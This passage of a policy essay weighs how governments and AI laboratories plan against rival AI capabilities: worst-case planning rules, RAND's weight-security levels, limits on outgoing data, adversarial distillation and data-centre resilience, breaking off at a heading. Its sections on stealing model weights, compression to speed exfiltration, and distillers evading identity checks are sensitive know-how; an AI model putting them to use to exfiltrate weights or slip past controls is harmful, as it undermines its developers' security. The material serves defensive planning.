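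One of his tasks is to stop an invading army within about 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defender's sensors, command posts and aircraft must be working from about the first day. The planner can work this out without knowing whose army it is.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an attacker needs three days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and a power company needs thirty days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 27 days, whether the attacker is a Chinese military laboratory or a criminal with a free copy of GLM-5.3. The company can install the fix faster or cut the vulnerable machines off from the network until it is installed.

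Capabilities-based planning gives less guidance on how much preparation is enough. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a critic of American military spending, complained that "uncertainty hawks" at the Pentagon had replaced the Soviet threat with uncertainty, and so kept budgets high when few actual threats justified them. Air & Space Forces Magazine recommends combining capabilities-based and threat-based planning. For AI, planners could use the task to decide what has to keep working, and evidence about rivals to decide how strong an attack it has to withstand.

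### Reasonable worst cases and tested assumptions

British planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Under an internal method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by evidence. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill, and officials give that scenario a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years. They assess cyber attacks and other malicious risks over two years, because such threats change faster. Panels that include outside experts then challenge the results.

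The method has two weaknesses for AI. First, a single scenario can focus planners on only one version of a danger. The Covid inquiry's first report concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended that the government examine a range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. Second, the method needs evidence. The internal note appears to leave out risks that officials have too little evidence to assess, which will often include a rival's secret model.

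RAND developed another method, assumption-based planning, for the U.S. Army. It belongs to the body of work that Davis (2012) surveys in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*. Planners start from an existing plan and work backwards:

1. They list everything the plan takes for granted, including what nobody wrote down.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change a lot if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime).
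3. For each of these they choose signposts that would show it failing, shaping actions that help keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

A power company might assume that no rival has a model able to run a long attack without human help. That assumption is vulnerable because Kimi K3 has completed one attack on AISI's simulated network. A signpost would be an open-weight model that completes the attack most of the time. A government could shape events by guarding its own companies' models, and the power company could hedge by rehearsing how to run the grid by hand.

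In robust decision making, analysts simulate a plan under many combinations of uncertain conditions, find the combinations in which it fails, then change the plan and simulate it again. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the choice of munitions, looking for a mix that would do well across many possible threats and budgets. Planners can use the method without agreeing on which future is most likely, but they need a model of how much damage an attack would cause under each set of conditions. Decades of tests support such models for munitions, but almost nothing comparable exists for AI.

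### The case for assuming the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that governments usually see the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for the hardest form it could take. George W. Bush wanted fewer commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Each administration had to remake its strategy quickly. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause greater disruption, perhaps within one presidential term, and want leaders to work out their hardest choices in advance, whether or not they believe the industry's forecasts.

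Others have made the recommendation more specific. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told Congress that the government should have plans ready in case people lose control of an AI system or China unexpectedly gets ahead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also recommended contingency plans, so that officials could act faster.

All three of Chorev and Predd's examples are crises that happened. A fair test would also count the worst cases that governments prepared for but that never happened, such as the hundreds of Soviet missiles that American agencies expected in the early 1960s. With those included, the record supports writing plans much more strongly than it supports spending on the scale of the worst case. A contingency plan takes some officials' time to write, and a government doesn't have to use it. Chorev and Predd call for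 humility, practical steps and a readiness to adapt, which is milder than their title suggests.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, distrust any strategy that relies on one forecast. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), they lay out eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off with uneven abilities, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

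| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that others will fear |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Make the country able to withstand attacks |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences |
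| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term and adopt AI early |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Make AI safe and share the gains |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad first |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make allied systems the world's default |

Planners take the world they think most likely as their base case and test each policy against it. They then consider the most dangerous worlds, even improbable ones. They ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong.

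In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced. In World Three, the same controls on chips would be nearly useless if China had its own alternative, and in World Seven they might even hold back the spread of American systems. Secrecy is useful in World One, where models are hard to copy, but does little good in World Seven. Stronger cyber defences are the main task in World Three and would be useful in all the others, so a government that can't tell which world it is in has good reason to start with them.

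The three questions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can misstate how likely a world is. Suppose a planner sees a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence, a 50 per cent chance that catching up is hard and a 40 per cent chance that China is racing. Multiplying these gives World One a 4 per cent chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence. If the chance of a race in that case is 90 per cent, the chance of World One rises to 9 per cent.

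The framework also doesn't measure how much worse one mistake is than another. A planner choosing between spending a little and spending a lot needs at least a rough estimate of the losses from each mistake.

### Three rules and one table of losses

Suppose a government can take one of three postures. The basic posture is ordinary security and routine repairs. The hedged posture adds faster repairs, better protection for model weights and backups for essential services. The maximal posture is a crash programme that also moves data centres and takes many systems offline. The rival may be behind, level in cyber skills only, or ahead overall. The first three columns of numbers below show invented losses, which combine the cost of the posture with the damage the rival could still do.

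| Posture | Rival behind | Level in cyber | Ahead overall | Worst loss | Greatest regret | Expected loss (75, 20, 5%) | Expected loss (90, 8, 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Hedged | 15 | 25 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Maximal | 50 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

A planner who minimises the worst loss looks only at the largest number in each row and chooses the maximal posture, whose worst result is 55. This is the strictest form of worst-case planning. It ignores probability, so the planner would make the same choice even if the rival had one chance in a million of being ahead. Compared with the hedged posture, the maximal posture's loss is 15 lower if the rival is ahead and 35 higher if the rival is behind.

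Regret is the difference between a government's loss and the smallest loss it could have had, given the rival's actual capabilities. If the rival is behind, the basic posture loses 5 and the maximal one 50, so a government that chose the maximal posture has a regret of 45. If the rival is ahead, the basic posture loses 100 when the smallest possible loss is 55, so its regret is also 45. The hedged posture's greatest regret is 15, so a planner who wants to minimise the greatest regret chooses it. Regret includes waste as well as damage, so this rule avoids both extremes.

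However, regret depends on which options are being compared. Suppose an official adds pre-emptive sabotage, with losses of 80, 70 and 20. Because sabotage would do well against a rival that is ahead, the hedged posture's greatest regret rises from 15 to 50, while the maximal posture's stays at 45. Planners following the rule would now choose the maximal posture, even though they have learned nothing new about the rival and have not chosen sabotage. Planners who use regret should therefore first remove any options they would never take.

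Expected loss multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. With chances of 75, 20 and 5 per cent, the basic posture gives

0.75 × 5 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 20.75

and the hedged one 19.75, so the hedged posture wins narrowly. At 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the basic posture wins. In general, hedging has the lower expected loss when

45q + 40a > 10

where q is the probability that the rival is level in cyber and a the probability that it is ahead. The changeover comes when the two together reach about 22 to 25 per cent. In the vocabulary of American intelligence, the choice turns on whether such a rival is "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The maximal posture has the lowest expected loss of the three only if the rival is more likely ahead than not, with a probability of at least 64 per cent.

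Public evidence favours the hedged posture if the invented losses are roughly right. GLM-5.3 matched a four-month-old American model at building exploits, and a specialised secret model could be better. It seems reasonable to assume at least a one-in-four chance that China is level with America in cyber, or will be before new defences are ready. A secret general model ahead of every American one is much less likely. A planner with little confidence in any of these probabilities has another reason to hedge, because the hedged posture's loss is at most 10 higher than the basic posture's and can be up to 35 lower.

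All three rules assume that the rival doesn't respond to the choice, but a real rival does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game, each choosing with the other in mind. If the maximal posture provoked a Chinese crash programme, the table would make that posture look better than it is.

### A separate choice for each domain

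A government can avoid choosing one posture for everything. It can assume the worst where a defence is cheap, slow to build and useful anyway, and demand stronger evidence where a response is provocative or irreversible. Let c be the cost of a response, b the benefit it brings whatever the rival has, r the expected harm from the rival's reaction, and H the damage it prevents if the rival is strong. The response is worthwhile if the probability p of a strong rival satisfies

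p > (c + r − b) / H

With invented values of c = 10, b = 8, r = 0 and H = 40 for a repair programme, a 5 per cent chance of a strong rival is enough to justify the repairs. If b were 10 or more, the government should repair the software even if it had no rival.

The longer a defence takes to put in place, the earlier a government needs to decide on it. If a rival will match today's best hacking model in six months and the repairs take eighteen, a government that starts now will still be exposed for a year. If it waits six months for proof, it will be exposed for eighteen months. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes the same problem in weapons programmes. Construction of the first submarine of America's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. AI could speed up the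 science that rivals use against such submarines long before then.

| Response | Cheap? | Slow to build? | Useful anyway? | Provocative or irreversible? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Usually | Yes, for old systems | Yes | No | Very little |
| Weight security | Moderately | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Little |
| Dispersing data centres | No | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Considerable |
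| Pre-emptive sabotage | To launch, yes | Varies | No | Both | Very strong |

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise governments to expect malicious users to carry out cyberattacks with AI, even though nobody knows how capable the tools will be or when. Patching, the repair of known software flaws, is clearly worthwhile even if China is far behind in AI, because criminals exploit the same flaws as spies. But that doesn't justify skipping tests to save time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the British government has since added a scenario for such failures to its risk register.

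Weight security protects models from theft, whether by rivals, criminals, disloyal employees or people in other countries. It takes time to put in place, because a company must hire staff and rebuild computer systems. The company should therefore assume that its rivals will send their best hackers, however capable it thinks their AI models are. The strictest measures are less clearly worthwhile, because they are expensive and slow down researchers. Before adopting them, a company would need to consider how much damage a thief could do with the particular model.

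Dispersing data centres is the hardest of the four cases. Spreading computing across many sites would help after an attack, a storm or a power cut, but the sites are expensive and each needs guards and network links. A rival may also suspect that the government is hiding its computing power. With invented values of c = 30, b = 5, r = 5 and H = 50, dispersal is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival is strong is above 60 per cent. A government could reasonably keep backups for hospitals, banks and the armed forces in separate places and influence where companies put new sites, without paying to move existing ones.

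Pre-emptive sabotage fails the rule unless the evidence is very strong. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues for a credible threat of attack, along with more capacity for cyberattacks and closer surveillance of rival AI programmes. Surveillance does well under the rule because it is useful whatever it finds and a government can stop it. At the losses used above, however, sabotage beats the hedged posture only if the probability that the rival is ahead overall is at least 47 per cent, or at least 57 per cent if the alternative is that the rival is behind in everything. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overpower them.

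Supporters of sabotage can reply that strong evidence may arrive too late. This is a real drawback of the rule, which in practice comes close to forbidding sabotage. But a mistaken attack can't be undone, and a government that mistakenly waits still has its other defences. The most plausible kind of secret project, a small team training a specialised model, would also be very hard to find and destroy.

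Some responses are both slow to prepare and provocative, and for these the rule leads to conflicting advice. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to strike back, so that no single AI breakthrough could disarm the United States. They add that the country has already developed some options it chose not to deploy. Developing options without deploying them is a sensible compromise, because it removes much of the delay and a government can still decide against deployment.

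Agencies can easily abuse this rule by calling their favourite projects cheap and useful in any case. Twenty cheap programmes can also cost as much as one expensive one. A finance ministry can guard against both problems by setting a total budget first and ranking proposals by p × H + b − r per unit of cost, which makes each agency state its benefits in numbers that others can challenge. Generous and colleagues see the opposite danger, a long-standing reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive.

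Several sources support starting with defences that don't depend on a forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries which handle accidents and misuse well will gain more from AI in the long run. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, adds a political reason to prepare early. If AI causes serious disruption first, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

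### Governments without a frontier laboratory

Most governments have no company that builds frontier models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. A country such as the Netherlands has few valuable model weights to protect and could not run a crash programme to overtake China.

A country with no frontier models of its own has a simpler choice if the maximal posture is impossible, because only the basic and hedged rows of the table remain. The hedged posture has the smaller worst loss (70 against 100) and the smaller greatest regret (10 against 35), so the two rules that ignore probability now both favour it. Expected loss still favours hedging once the chance of a strong rival passes about a quarter. That chance is high for such a country, because many possible attackers can use better AI than it can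 build. Hedging may cost a small country proportionally more, but it can share the cost of testing and repairs with its allies.

Such a government should also worry more about who can use a model than about who built it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers would have needed much the same defences against a foreign state. A government can download the best open-weight model, test it against its own networks, and treat the result as the minimum threat it has to prepare for.

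It also has to plan for losing access to the models it relies on for defence. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off in a dispute over tax or regulation. A supplier's government can also cause a cutoff, as when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from everyone, including allies. A second supplier, or enough local chips to run an open-weight model, would be a useful hedge even if no rival ever attacked.

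Canada has begun this kind of planning. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. As with Chorev and Predd's proposal, the case for assessing these scenarios is much stronger than the case for paying to prepare for all of them.

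### Signs of a bad assumption

Bad planning assumptions often set no upper limit on a rival's capabilities. "China may have capabilities we do not know about" is true, but no budget could cover every threat it includes. A usable assumption specifies a task and a level, for example that Chinese state hackers can find and exploit software flaws as well as the best American model on the market. It also identifies what agencies need not prepare for, such as a model that can take over a well-defended network without human help. British planners set this kind of limit by excluding extreme versions of a risk.

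An assumption with no expiry date is also suspect. After GLM-5.3's sudden jump in hacking skill, even the two-year period that British officials use for malicious risks looks long for AI. An old assumption can underestimate a rival's capabilities as easily as overestimate them. If the assumption has an expiry date, officials have to justify it again with current evidence.

The most serious fault a planning assumption can have is that no evidence could lower it. A planner could dismiss every weak Chinese model as a decoy, much as American analysts explained away the empty Iraqi sites. If investigators examined a year of Chinese intrusions and found no attack that needed more than a public model, officials would have a reason to lower the assumption, though a modest one, since a careful rival might save its best model for a war. Officials should decide in advance how much they would lower the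 assumption after such a finding.

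## Protecting models from theft and copying

A government that steals its rival's best model catches up with that model at once. The American lead in cyber skills gives companies about four months to repair their software, and they would lose that time if Chinese spies copied an American model before its release. The likelihood of such a theft depends mostly on how well the American developer guards the model's weights.

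Stealing a model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. After a theft, the developer cannot monitor what the thief does with the model or be sure of recovering every copy.

A stolen model doesn't give the thief the ability to build the next one, so the victim could regain its lead within months. Theft is more worrying when the model is good at AI research, because the thief could use it to build a successor. For this reason, The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the most valuable targets, and it warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about them than American security officials do.

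### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection a company needs to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
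|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others involve suppliers, eavesdropping, break-ins, or bribing and threatening staff. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. Spending more on defending against one group doesn't make up for neglecting another, because even perfect software won't stop a bribed guard from letting someone in.

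The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5. It also had reason to think public estimates of the threat are too low, because many of the national security experts said most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

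### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

Outside estimates put the frontier laboratories at around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes their security as broadly equivalent to that level. In an undated talk, *Security*, the leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few might have started on SL4. If these estimates are right, the laboratories can probably stop criminal gangs but not a determined intelligence agency. RAND didn't design its levels as a compliance standard, so outsiders would struggle to check a company's claim to have reached one.

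Some known breaches exposed secrets or gave outsiders access to a model, but no theft of weights was reported. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its AI systems were designed. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows that a laboratory's security also depends on its contractors.

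The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has written the most ambitious plan. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the standard commits neither company to anything. The task force aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a laboratory to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

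That may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want to protect a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Six months is also longer than the American lead in cyber skills. The task force has therefore started with what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and vetted staff.

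RAND expects that SL5 would also require help from the national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for the National Security Agency (NSA) to help developers and data centres detect intruders, as it already does for other industries. The Cipher Brief recommends that Washington designate AI as critical infrastructure and make one agency responsible for helping to protect it.

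### Guarding the weights

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of a model. Researchers may make copies on other servers for experiments, and each one gives a thief another target. At SL3, RAND recommends that a company keep its weights in a few central places and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy. Researchers then have to share the existing copies or wait for approval. Keeping fewer copies also makes the company more vulnerable to sabotage and power cuts.

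Limiting access to a model's weights reduces the number of people a spy can bribe, threaten or impersonate. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is about 63 per cent with 1,000 such people, 10 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 20. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own programs on them with a cap on the output. Other staff can use the model only through restricted software that never shows them the weights.

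Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access further, to the low tens of people, but others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rewrite it or do without. That would slow some safety research as well as product development. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access would also have to wait about a day, to give several people time to spot a malicious one.

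Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. With confidential computing, the chip creates a key that never leaves a protected area and decrypts the weights only there. The chip runs only code that the company has approved and signed, and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who controls the rest of the server should see nothing useful. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

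In March 2026, hardware was still not good enough for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs did not account for physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so laboratories have to request them early. Researchers would also have to get their code tested and signed before running it on the weights, which would be inconvenient for anyone who changes an experiment several times a day. IAPS proposes a small pilot to find out what such measures would cost.

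Vetting is the main defence against employees with legitimate access. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Colleagues can also help, since a U.S. Department of Defense study found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of the employee data thefts that led to convictions. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with interviews of employees and their references for the top tier. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights.

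A company vetting its staff lacks a government's files and legal powers, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Strict vetting also slows hiring and shrinks the pool of candidates. Excluding the many researchers in America who come from China would slow American research and might send some of them to Chinese laboratories.

Isolating networks probably slows research more than any other protection. RAND concluded in 2024 that commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose isolating the whole development network and keeping the weights in smaller "weight enclaves" within it. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and staff would have to carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives.

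Full isolation could rule out training one model across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini, because the sites have to exchange a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work if the sites exchanged drives once a day. Everything that enters the network, including training data, would also need screening. A laboratory can't sell access to a model that has no outside connection, so full isolation suits internal research models much better than products.

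### Limiting outgoing data

A company can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that over the network, whatever the method of attack. The time a theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit a second, and about 93 days at one megabit a second.

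RAND recommends much lower limits, expressed as a share of the weights' size. At SL3, researchers who can run any program on the weights should be able to extract a combined total of less than about 1 per cent a year. At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware-enforced limit of 5 per cent a year on all outgoing data.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time if the thief needs only a tenth of it |
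|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights' size a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The last column is the safer guide, because a thief can store each weight less precisely, or take only part of a model, and still have something useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days, although they tested it on small models. At one megabit a second, guards would have about three months to notice a theft without compression, but with it the theft could be over in little more than a week. At 5 per cent a year, the model would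 probably be out of date before the thief had all of it.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. That depends on who uses the model. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent a year would allow 50 gigabytes of output. A user who receives 5,000 words a day takes about 11 megabytes a year as plain text, so the limit would allow roughly 4,600 users. That is more than enough for a laboratory's own staff, though it would constrain researchers who need large files of results. It is far too little for a public chatbot with millions of customers.

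Compression can also help the defender, because ordinary text compresses more easily than weights do. If a company compressed its outgoing text tenfold, the same limit would allow about 46,000 users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests putting a weaker model between the public and the strongest model. The weaker model would send the stronger one questions that need only very short answers, then write the full reply.

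A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive or a server out of the building. It also can't protect training methods, which take up far less space than weights and are known to many more people. An engineer can remember a model's design and take it to a new job. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets, and the 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed design details but not weights. A rival with good methods still needs chips and time to train a model, so stolen methods help it catch up more slowly than stolen weights would.

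### Paying people to break in

Companies can test all these defences by paying outsiders to attack them. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite outside team a large budget, the system's designs and code, and an employee's login details, so that the team can also imitate a dishonest insider. For SL4, RAND recommends that testers try to get the weights out and have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

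The testers attack each layer of defence separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. This is strict, but the layers back each other up only if they are independent. If they are, and an attacker has a one-in-four chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 1 in 16, and through four, 1 in 256. But an administrator with access to all four could defeat them together.

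Attack exercises slow research less than isolation does. They take engineers' time, mostly to fix what the testers find, and the company has to vet the testers, who become insiders. A laboratory near SL3 would do well to start by running these exercises, keeping fewer copies of its models and tightening access, because none of these steps has to wait for new chips or buildings. It should order the chips and buildings at the same time, but accept full isolation only for models whose theft would do serious harm.

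### Copying a model without its weights

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Guarding the weights doesn't stop this, because the developer sells those answers. Distillation is also a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

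OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in early 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, breaking the developers' terms of use. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

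Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, Z.ai, for example, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role and thought the government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

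Much of the evidence has to come from the American developers, since they hold the records of who used their models. Warning signs include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. These signs are good evidence of bulk use but weaker evidence of who is behind it. Chinese users can't legally get many American AI services, so intermediaries resell access on a grey market. The law and national security publication Lawfare reports that their customers include students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

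Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment from The Next Web or other reporters, so the public denial comes only from the Chinese government. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington will use the accusation to justify export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms. Even if the analysis is right about American motives, the accusation could still be true.

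The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That data may not have cost much, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $150,000. The main omission is the much larger sum that American developers spent creating the abilities that distillation copied.

### Making distillation harder

American developers can check customers' identities more strictly, look for suspicious patterns and share what they find with one another and with cloud companies. Sharing matters because the Chinese companies spread their requests over many services, so no single provider sees the whole campaign. Identity checks help less than they might because, according to Lawfare, intermediaries supply false identities and sometimes recruit real people to pass the checks. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*,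 Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much.

Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. They can show less of the model's reasoning, vary its style or quietly send suspicious customers to a weaker model. When a developer suspects malicious distillation, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers without telling the customer.

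Secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers could harm many innocent customers. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, the detector would flag 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers, so about 91 per cent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A hospital or a software company could get worse answers without knowing it. Developers should therefore start with changes that keep the answers correct, such as hiding some of the reasoning, and deliberately degrade answers only for confirmed distillers. Hiding reasoning also hinders honest researchers, who use it to study how models behave.

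A developer can avoid distillation altogether by not selling access to its best model, but it then gives up the revenue and its customers cannot use the model.

### How much of China's progress is copied?

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" in AI relied on capabilities extracted from American models. The Institute for Progress says distillation has roughly halved the lag that China's shortage of computing power would otherwise cause. But better methods, uncounted chips or anything else that helped Chinese developers would also shorten the measured lag.

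The quantities suggest that distillation matters more for some abilities than others. Alibaba trained its Qwen2 model on 7 trillion tokens, according to Brown and colleagues, and ten billion distilled tokens would be about 0.14 per cent of that. This is far too little to teach a model language and general knowledge, but it could be enough to change how a trained model reasons or writes code. The agencies say the companies were after those skills.

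Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill to further training, which is consistent with the advisory because such training can include distilled answers. But Brown and colleagues note that a model distilled from another's answers usually performs significantly worse than the original. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on one private test of hacking skill, which would be surprising if Z.ai had only copied. Distillation probably explains a good part of China's short lag in reasoning and coding, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of all six companies' work.

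Planners can decide which software to repair without knowing how much Chinese developers depend on copying. A model that can break into a power company is just as dangerous if it learned how from Claude. The question matters more for forecasting. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, American companies could lengthen the lag by preventing it. If American companies make copying much harder and the lag doesn't grow over several Chinese releases, distillation was less important than the agencies believe.

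## Keeping data centres running under attack

An attacker who can't steal or copy a model may still be able to stop its owner from running it. Large AI data centres are easy to find, and some of their most fragile equipment stands outdoors. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, drones knocked out cloud data centres in the Gulf. That autumn South Korean financial firms reported dozens of breaches, and a hacker using AI tools was behind at least some of them.

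### What a large site needs

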